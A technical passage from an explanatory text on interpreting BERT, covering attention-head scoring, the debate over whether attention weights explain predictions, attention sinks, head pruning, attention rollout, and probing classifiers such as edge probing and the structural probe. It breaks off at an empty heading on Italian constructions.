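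Averaging over many inputs avoids hand-picking but can hide how much a head varies. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, addressed this with a score that works for any proposed role. For a token $t$ in an input of $n$ tokens, let $S$ be the set of tokens that a head with the role should attend to. The score is the average weight on $S$ divided by the average weight on all tokens:

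$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{ts}}{1/n}$$

In the invented example, the input has 11 tokens and the attention weight from "keys" to "lost" is 0.45, so $\beta$ is 0.45 × 11, or about 5. Pande and colleagues assigned a role to a head only if its mean score over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3. One head in their paper averages above 3 but fails the test because its scores vary widely between inputs. Since the test only checks the mean, a head that passes may still have the role on only some inputs.

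Pande and colleagues ran the test on a BERT-base model they trained themselves and fine-tuned on four tasks. On average, 73% of heads favoured [SEP] or [CLS], and only 9% had none of the tested roles. Of the heads with a syntactic role, 71% also favoured nearby tokens. The five patterns hide this overlap because they assign each head to only one type.

Most of these results describe single trained networks, and a network trained from other random starting weights might have different heads. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three BERT-base models and also examined public retrainings of BERT. Heads that find parents appeared abruptly early in training in every run they followed, so these heads are not peculiar to Google's weights. But across 25 retrained models, those whose heads found more parents did not do significantly better on BLiMP or at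 predicting hidden words. The models share one training recipe and may differ too little for a link to show. Still, a head's accuracy at finding parents cannot be used to measure how well the model handles grammar.

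## Whether attention weights show what BERT uses

An attention head that links 87% of objects to their verbs shows where one of BERT's weighted sums gets its vectors, but BERT's predictions may not depend on that link. When BERT appeared, researchers had long treated attention weights in older networks as explanations. Their papers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for a network's decision.

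### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice mainly on LSTMs with a single attention layer. The LSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. One set of attention weights combines these vectors into one, which a classifier uses to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained such networks to judge film reviews, sort news articles, find diagnoses in hospital records and answer questions.

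Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures. They compared the weights with two such measures, the gradient (how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes) and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. On film reviews, the ranking of words by weight had an average correlation of 0.37 with the ranking by gradient and about 0.3 with the ranking from leaving words out (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM lowers the correlation by mixing words together, so that a large weight on the vector at "waste" may reflect information from elsewhere in the review.

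They also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions. For one negative review, the network gave "waste" a large weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and found weights that favoured "was" instead but gave the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. Across their datasets, they could often find weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic, probably because those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

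The network's formula shows how this can happen. If $h_t$ is the LSTM's vector for word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its weight, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right) = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $\theta$ belongs to the classifier and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction depends only on a weighted average of the scores $s_t$. If the LSTM has spread the bad news through the review, so that most words have scores near −4.6, almost any weights give a prediction near 0.01.

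*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. It did not examine how words shape those vectors. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the classifier again. Their networks sorted texts into five or ten categories. Some had a recurrent encoder, some used convolutions (which combine each word with its close neighbours), and some had no encoder.

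Erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights were usually similar in size. But erasing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of texts, even in networks that usually spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith then erased weights one after another until the decision changed. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, over half of the texts needed fewer erasures when the weights were erased in order of their gradients than in order of their size. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

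### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters it learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so for a review of that length the search could adjust 179 weights and had to keep only the prediction nearly unchanged.

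Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions with different weights. For each text, they minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference in weights counts. Such networks do exist. One matched the original's F1 score on film reviews (0.906 against 0.902), and its weights differed from the original's by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. For a given change in the predictions, however, the weights could not move nearly as far as the separate searches had suggested.

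They also tested whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and trained it on the same task. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
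| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM does only slightly worse on film sentences when every word gets the same weight. On two news tasks it lost less than a point, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks, arguing that changing the weights proves nothing if the network does not need them. On every task, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with equal ones. On three of the four tasks, it did much worse with the imitator's weights than with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words bear on the answer.

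Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what actually produced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention weights as *an* explanation in the plausible sense. With their own imitator models, they also confirm that on some tasks the weights can't be read as the single faithful explanation.

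### What carries over to BERT

None of these experiments used BERT, so their results don't measure how much BERT's predictions would change with different attention weights. In the LSTMs, the classifier received only the output of one attention layer. BERT has many heads, and each layer adds their output to its input vector, so a prediction can stay the same when one head changes, for reasons that don't apply to the LSTMs.

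Jain and Wallace's concern about mixing applies to BERT too, because from the second layer onwards its heads combine vectors that already contain information from other words. So does Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand that researchers show a model needs its attention before interpreting that attention. BERT does need attention, since nothing else in it moves information between words, but this does not show that any particular head or weight is important. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments. For BERT, other reasons for caution follow directly from how a head computes its output.

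### Weight times length

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, and the layer then multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged these steps so that each token has a separate term:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the layer's input vector at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the size of this contribution by the vector's length, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, which equals the attention weight times the length of $f(x_j)$.

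In the invented example, the object head gives 0.90 of the weight from "to" to [SEP] and 0.03 to "lost". If $f(x)$ has length 0.2 for [SEP] and 10 for every other token, [SEP] contributes a vector of length 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18, and "lost" contributes one of length 0.03 × 10 = 0.30. So "lost" contributes more than [SEP] even though it gets a thirtieth of the weight. The other tokens share the remaining 0.07 and add at most 0.7. The head's output at "to" therefore has length at most 1.18, whereas it could reach 10 if all the weight went to ordinary words.

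Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so weights and contributions can differ noticeably even for ordinary tokens. The difference was much larger for [SEP], whose vector tended to be shortest where its weight was largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and close to zero for other tokens. All the tokens that seem to dominate BERT's attention generally contribute little.

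More frequent words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and a word's position in the frequency list, with the most common word first, was 0.75. Word frequency had almost no correlation with the attention weights (0.06), so BERT reduces the influence of common words mostly by giving them shorter vectors.

Length is still an incomplete measure of contribution. It doesn't account for direction, so two tokens can contribute long vectors that largely cancel out. It also covers only one layer, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

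### Many weights, one output

If a text is long enough, a head can produce exactly the same output from different attention weights. Suppose, in the simplest case, that each value vector is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 2, and so do (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). They differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), whose entries add up to zero and which contributes 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 to the output. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether the head favoured the middle token or the other two.

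Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the same thing happens in BERT. For an input of $n$ tokens, let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(x_j)$. If $a$ is the row of weights from one position, the head's output there is $aT$. Every row of $T$ comes from a value vector of 64 numbers, so $T$ has at most 64 linearly independent rows. When $n > 64$, some rows are therefore combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors $\tilde{a}$ with $\tilde{a}T = 0$. Adding one of these to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

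$$(a + \tilde{a})\,T = aT, \qquad \dim\{\tilde{a} : \tilde{a}T = 0\} \geq n - 64$$

The new weights must also add up to one and must not be negative. For them to add up to one, the numbers in $\tilde{a}$ must add up to zero, which removes at most one more dimension and leaves at least $n - 65$. Softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. Alternative weights therefore exist for any input of 66 tokens or more. An input of 128 tokens, the length in much of the research on BERT's attention, has at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The argument does not apply to short sentences such as the eleven-token example with "keys".

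Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and called the rest "effective attention". In BERT-base, effective attention equals the raw weights for inputs of up to 64 tokens and resembles them less as inputs get longer. Raw attention to [SEP] peaks in the middle layers and raw attention to punctuation peaks in the last ones, but effective attention has neither peak. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on several tasks and also found that effective attention is less strongly linked to [SEP]. They recommend using it to study what the model does.

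Effective attention is also hard to interpret. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights reduce to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which does not add up to one. The third token gets three times as much as the first, although the head weighted those two equally in both sets. In other cases the numbers can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) changes the method so that the result always adds up to one, which gives each token in the example exactly a third. This version can still produce negative numbers. For example, with the values 0, 1 and 3 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third token gets about −0.13.

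In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that Brunner and colleagues had ignored how a head produces its weights. The scores that go into softmax are dot products of queries and keys with 64 numbers each, so the grid of scores for a whole input has at most 64 independent rows. A set of alternative weights may need a grid with more, which the head cannot produce. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small one-layer Transformer on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every set needed a grid with more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced any of them.

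A random search that finds no possible alternative weights does not prove that none exist, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard the weights as non-unique in principle. Their objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's, as both require alternative weights to be something the network could compute. But even if a head could have produced only one set of weights, part of that set may have no effect on later computation, so the objection does not establish that the weights show what BERT uses.

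### Attention to [SEP] as a way to do nothing

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one at every position, even where the head has nothing useful to add. This would explain why heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply, as Clark and colleagues suspected they do. Clark and colleagues also considered whether [SEP] gathers information about the whole segment that other heads then use. They doubted this because [SEP] would have to attend broadly to the segment, and it doesn't.

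To test their explanation, Clark and colleagues calculated gradients, which measure how much BERT's loss on hidden words changes when an attention weight changes slightly. For [SEP], these gradients drop to almost nothing from layer 5 onwards, the same layers in which heads start to attend to it heavily. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] therefore makes little difference to BERT's predictions.

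Kobayashi and colleagues' short vectors help explain this. If $L$ is the loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

so a short $f(x_j)$ tends to make the gradient small. The two findings support the same account, but they are not fully independent evidence for it.

A small gradient also does not mean that a head could do without [SEP]. The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, but softmax would give any weight taken from [SEP] to other tokens. In the invented example, erasing the 0.90 on [SEP] and rescaling the rest, as Serrano and Smith did in their networks, would multiply the contributions of the other words by ten, so the head would add a long vector at "to". Attention to [SEP] can matter a great deal because it keeps weight off other words, even though [SEP] itself contributes almost nothing.

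Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) reached the same explanation in *Quantizable Transformers* while working on an engineering problem. BERT produces a few extremely large internal values, which make it hard to run the model with low-precision numbers. In a fine-tuned BERT-base, over 97% of the extreme values in the layers they examined occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. The dimension with the most extreme values corresponded to an attention head that gave nearly all its weight to these tokens, which had small value vectors.

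They traced the extreme values to softmax. To give a word 10,000 times less weight than [SEP], a head must score it about 9.2 lower, and a weight of exactly zero would require an infinite gap. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which requires the previous layer to produce ever larger values.

If this explanation is right, the extreme values should shrink when heads have an easier way to do nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by training new BERT-base models with a modified softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at zero and one. With their setting, any weight below about 0.03 became exactly zero. The largest values in the attention layers' output fell from an average of 735 to 20, and the model predicted hidden words slightly better (a perplexity of 4.41 instead of 4.49, where lower is better). Another version, which multiplied each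 head's output by a learned number between zero and one so that the head could be switched off, reduced the largest values to 39. Because these experiments changed the model and measured the result, they are stronger evidence for the do-nothing account than the gradients or the lengths.

### Attention sinks in newer models

Later models do the same thing with other tokens. Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 210 studies of sinks and counts BERT's [SEP] and [CLS] among the examples. LLaMA and similar models predict the next word and have no [SEP] in the middle of a text. In 98% of their heads, the first token gets the most attention. Since 2025, much of the research has been on removing sinks, often with learned switches like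 the one Bondarenko and colleagues tested.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for attention sinks. It studies a task in which a model must act when a trigger appears and do nothing otherwise, and proves that any model that solves this task with softmax attention must form a sink. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve it without a sink. Some real heads behave similarly. For example, one head in Llama 2 attends to various tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in ordinary prose.

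But the do-nothing account may not explain every sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that do nothing from "broadcast" sinks, which send the same information to many positions. The two kinds look alike in attention maps, but the value vectors of a do-nothing sink have almost no length. They found both kinds in image-processing Transformers, where adding switches removed the do-nothing sinks but increased the broadcast sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the parts of GPT-2 that create its sink and points out that other models have sinks without one or another of these parts, so no single mechanism can explain all sinks. The short vectors at [SEP] are good evidence that BERT's main sink does nothing, but attention weights alone could not have shown this.

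### Removing heads

Deleting a head is a more direct test of whether a model needs it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that many layers of trained Transformers can work with a single head without losing accuracy, as long as the other layers keep all of theirs. Deleting the least important heads across the whole network also did little harm while most heads remained, but performance collapsed beyond that point. In a translation model, removing heads that connect the two languages did much more harm than removing heads that connect words within one language.

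Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied translation models in the same year and concluded, in their subtitle, that "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". This suggests that a head with a clear role is more likely to matter, although in BERT the appearance of a head's attention map doesn't reliably predict whether the head survives pruning.

These results make it harder to claim that BERT uses a particular head. If accuracy barely changes after researchers remove a head, the head may have done nothing, or other heads may have supplied the same information. Removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish these cases. Total accuracy may also hide damage to one kind of sentence. For example, a head that finds grammatical objects could matter for a few constructions but barely affect a benchmark score. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026)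 therefore treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses that researchers need to test by removing or changing heads.

### Tracing attention across layers

Even a complete account of one head would miss information that travels in stages, such as the plural of "keys" reaching [MASK] through "cabinet". Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to follow such routes in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along every route and adds up the results. If $A^{(l)}$ is the grid of weights in layer $l$, averaged over its heads, then

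$$R^{(l)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the vector that each position carries forward unchanged, which rollout assumes is half of the result. Row $i$ of $R^{(l)}$ estimates how much each input token has contributed to position $i$ after layer $l$.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "cabinet" gives 0.6 of its weight to "keys", and in the second, [MASK] gives 0.5 to "cabinet". If [MASK] never attends to "keys" directly and there are no other routes, the raw weights show no connection between them. Rollout halves the two weights and multiplies them, which gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The other method, attention flow, treats the halved weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from "keys" to [MASK]. The result is 0.25, the capacity of the narrowest pipe on the route.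 Abnar and Zuidema found that both methods matched gradients, and the effect of leaving words out, more closely than raw weights did.

Both methods still start from attention weights, so a large weight on [SEP] counts in full even if [SEP] contributes a tiny vector. Averaging over heads hides differences between them. The equal split between old and new information is an assumption. The calculation also omits the feed-forward networks, which change the vectors in every layer too.

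Brunner and colleagues used gradients instead of attention weights to estimate how much each input token influences the vector at each position of BERT. The influence of a position's own token falls with every layer, though it usually remains larger than that of any other single token. Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby words. The label "keys" on an attention map therefore often identifies the token that contributes most to the vector, but it leaves out what the other tokens contribute.

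Gradients also have limits, since they measure the effect of tiny changes in a network that does not respond in proportion to larger ones. But they account for the value vectors and feed-forward networks that rollout leaves out. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who asked why researchers rely on attention to find out which input words matter when methods designed for that purpose already exist. There is little reason to use raw weights for that purpose, but they remain useful for the narrower question of where a particular head takes its vectors from.

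## How probing classifiers work and what they found in BERT

Attention weights show where a head takes its vectors from. To find out what those vectors contain, researchers train probes on them. The probe described earlier had only two possible answers, whether a noun was singular or plural. Most studies use probes with more labels and compare them across layers to see where in the network a property becomes easy to recover.

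### The procedure

Probing for parts of speech follows the same steps as probing for grammatical number. The researcher takes text in which people have labelled every word, stores each word's vector from one layer of the frozen BERT-base, trains a classifier on most of these vectors and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for all 12 layers, and for the embeddings that enter the first one (layer 0), gives 13 probes to compare.

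With more than two labels, the formula for a linear probe becomes

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h + b_{c'})}$$

where $h$ is the stored vector and each label $c$ now has its own direction $w_c$ and constant $b_c$. With five labels and vectors of 768 numbers, the probe has 3,845 values to learn.

Researchers often choose a linear probe because it can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in $h$. A high score is therefore more likely to reflect information that BERT already encodes in a simple form, whereas a larger network might work out the answer itself. Control tasks and similar checks test how well this precaution works.

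Each layer computes its vectors from the layer below, so no layer can contain information about the sentence that the input lacked. If a probe does better at layer 6 than at layer 0, the information has become available at the word being probed in a form that a simple classifier can use.

### Edge probing

Many labels apply to phrases or pairs of phrases rather than single words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues developed edge probing in *What do you learn from context?* (2019) to put all such tasks in one format. The probe receives one or two spans of text and predicts a label for them. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the pair "join" and "Pierre Vinken" should get the label for the participant who acts, and the pair "join" and "the board" should get the label for the thing acted on.

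The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have been added to those vectors by the model. The probe is given the spans and only has to label them, which is easier than full parsing. *What do you learn from context?* therefore warns against comparing its scores with those of systems that both find and label spans.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing to compare BERT's layers and find out whether they follow an order similar to that of the classical pipeline. This older design for language software tagged parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what and which expressions referred to the same thing.

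Their probe does not read one layer at a time. It reads a weighted mix of all layers from 0 up to some layer $\ell$:

$$m_i^{(\ell)} = \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s_k\, h_i^{(k)}$$

where $h_i^{(k)}$ is the vector at position $i$ in layer $k$. The probe learns the weights $s_k$, which add up to one, and the scaling factor $\gamma$ along with its other parameters. This setup gives two measures of where a task is solved. The centre of gravity is the average layer number weighted by $s_k$, when the probe can use every layer. The expected layer comes from a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $S(\ell)$ is the score with layers 0 to $\ell$, then

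$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1), \qquad E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If a three-layer model scores 80 at layer 0 and then 86, 89 and 90, the gains are 6, 3 and 1, and the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. The calculation leaves out the 80 points scored at layer 0, so the expected layer describes where the improvement comes from, even if most of the task needed no context.

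The table gives both measures for BERT-large, which has 24 layers.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Noun, verb and so on | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | Type of phrase | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Entities | Person, place, organisation | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | Subject, object and so on | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 6.5 | 13.6 |
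| Relations | How two entities are connected | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 9.9 | 12.7 |

By expected layer, the order is close to that of the old pipeline, with parts of speech first, then syntax, semantic roles and coreference.

Individual sentences often depart from the pipeline order. Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a team. The entity probe first labelled "toronto" a place, then changed the label to organisation between layers 3 and 7. By layer 2 or 3, the role probe had already identified it as the thing acted on. In a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers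 3 to 5, and its entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information, which a strict pipeline cannot do.

### Objections to the layer order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the pipeline order statistically. A task's place in the pipeline correlates strongly with its expected layer (0.933) but only weakly with its centre of gravity (0.319, which is not significant for eight tasks). In the table, six of the eight tasks have centres of gravity between 12.7 and 13.8.

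Their main objection is that a high expected layer can mean either that a task's gains come late or only that they are spread out. A task that improved by the same amount at each of the 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, higher than any in the table. The largest gain came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at the first layer for six of them. Tasks later in the pipeline have more evenly spread gains. Niu and colleagues argue that the results fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

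They also ranked the layers by gain for each task and measured how closely that ranking followed layer order. A higher value means earlier gains. Parts of speech still came first (0.66), but coreference (0.43) came slightly ahead of constituents (0.41).

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) points out that the centre of gravity can mislead because its mixing weights don't account for differences in vector length between layers. A layer with long vectors can contribute a lot even with a small weight, much as a token with a long value vector can in an attention head. The paper also found that the location of linguistic information varies among BERT's relatives. ELECTRA has more of it in deep layers and XLNet has more in early ones.

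The choice of test sentences also affects the results. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings but questioned whether the type of task explains them. They examined context length, the distance from the first to the last token that a label covers. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer in BERT-base rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

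Comparing averages over each task's dataset can mislead when the examples differ in length. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But if all the dependencies span nine or more tokens and all the entities span three to five, dependencies have the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders, out of 5,040 permutations. These mixes are extreme, and some pairs of tasks kept their order throughout. Still, example lengths do differ between datasets for different tasks, and an average over each dataset can't separate the effect of length from that of the task.

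Probes applied to one layer at a time also separate syntax from meaning poorly. Niu and colleagues re-examined scores from ten sentence-level tasks. Other researchers had summarised these scores as showing surface information in the bottom layers of BERT-base, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Scores for the two surface tasks, sentence length and which words occur, peaked early, at layers 3 and 4. Scores for all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked at layers 6 to 9. For tense, the scores at layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points, so the choice of a best layer means little.

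Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each word and each layer, separately for every sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds. In six of the ten tasks, the layer with the most weight varied between sentences by a standard deviation of more than one layer, and it also changed with the seed. The word with the most weight was much more stable. The probe put its weight on the verb when predicting tense, and on the subject noun when predicting whether the subject was singular or plural. In both tasks, the weight usually fell on the same word at every layer.

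The GridLoc evidence relies on treating the probe's attention weights as a measure of importance. Serrano and Smith had warned against this, although Niu and colleagues cite them in support of it. The reanalysis of the published scores doesn't depend on GridLoc and is enough to make the three-part division doubtful.

Part of the original finding has held up in other models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found that tasks followed a similar order across the layers of BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and multilingual BERT. It also found that useful information was spread over many layers, and recommended combining vectors from several layers instead of picking the best one. Researchers can fairly safely say that BERT makes parts of speech recoverable early and that tasks needing more context improve over more layers. The evidence is too weak to assign syntax to one set of layers and meaning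 to another.

### The structural probe

Edge probing tests one link at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the vectors of a sentence encode its whole parse tree. Their probe has no labels to choose from. It learns a matrix $B$ that transforms every vector, and then measures the squared distance between each pair of words:

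$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2$$

The target is the number of links between the two words in the tree, $\Delta_{ij}$. For a sentence of $n$ words, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i<j} \left| \Delta_{ij} - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

added up over all the training sentences. The same matrix has to work for every sentence.

In the tree for "The guard lost keys yesterday", "The" depends on "guard", while "guard", "keys" and "yesterday" all depend on "lost". "The" is therefore two links from "lost" and three from "keys". "Keys" and "yesterday" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

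Four dimensions are enough to represent this tree exactly. Put "lost" at (0,0,0,0), "guard" at (1,0,0,0), "The" at (1,1,0,0), "keys" at (0,0,1,0) and "yesterday" at (0,0,0,1). The squared distance between "The" and "keys" is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and between "keys" and "yesterday" it is 1 + 1 = 2, matching the tree. Ordinary distances could not match it, because "guard", "keys" and "yesterday" would each have to be 1 from "lost" and 2 from each other. "Lost" would then have to be exactly halfway between every two of them, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances work because each link can have its own direction.

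To turn the probe's distances into a tree, researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "The" and "guard", 1.1 for "lost" and "keys", 1.2 for "guard" and "lost", 1.4 for "keys" and "yesterday", 1.6 for "lost" and "yesterday", and more than 1.6 for every other pair. The tree includes the first three links, but it joins "yesterday" to its nearest word, "keys", instead of to "lost". Three of the four links are correct, so the score is 75%. This measure, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, ignores both the type of a link and which of its two words depends on the other.

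On English newspaper text, Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered 79.8% of links from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next one scored 48.9%. The same kind of probe scored 59.8% on a more demanding baseline, an LSTM with random weights on top of word vectors from an older model, ELMo. Much of the probe's score therefore comes from word vectors and the probe's own training, but the remaining 20 points or more must come from what BERT learned. The probe scored 77.0% on trained ELMo, so BERT's lead over the best earlier model was small.

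These scores are far above the 52.0% that Limisiewicz and colleagues obtained by averaging attention heads. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on many parsed sentences and was not scored on the direction of links. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tests structural probes more severely, using nonsense sentences and a baseline that adds BERT's position embeddings to fixed word vectors.

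Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, combined the structural probe with the expected layer to find out whether small phrases or the overall clause becomes recoverable first. They trained the probe on 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia and separately scored the links between the main verb and its direct dependents and the links inside phrases such as the subject or object. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types tested, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than those around the verb.

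That order suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up, but the earlier objections apply here too. Links from the verb usually span more words than links inside a phrase, so length may explain some of the difference. Someya and colleagues also report that the timing of the verb's links differs between sentences where BERT gets subject-verb agreement right and those where it fails. That comparison is based on very few failures, 16 of their 1,000 sentence pairs for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large.

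### Why a linear probe can work

Researchers still train linear probes on BERT's successors, and some now try to explain why these simple classifiers succeed. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied six models, including ModernBERT, a redesigned version of BERT. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and trained probes to recover the subject, verb and object from a single vector for each sentence.

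If that vector were just a sum of word vectors, it would be the same when the actor and the chef swapped places. Zhang and McCoy propose that the model first combines each word with its role:

$$h \approx W\, \mathrm{vec}\left(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}\right) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and "vec" flattens the grid of numbers into one long list. If the role vectors are independent of each other, there is a vector $u$ whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the others. Multiplying the grid by $u$ leaves only the vector for "actor". This step is linear, so a linear probe can perform it.

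The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variance in ModernBERT's sentence vectors. Probes that Zhang and McCoy calculated from the fitted formula did about as well as probes trained in the usual way. The roles were known in advance because the sentences were so uniform, and ordinary text would be a much harder test.

### Italian constructions

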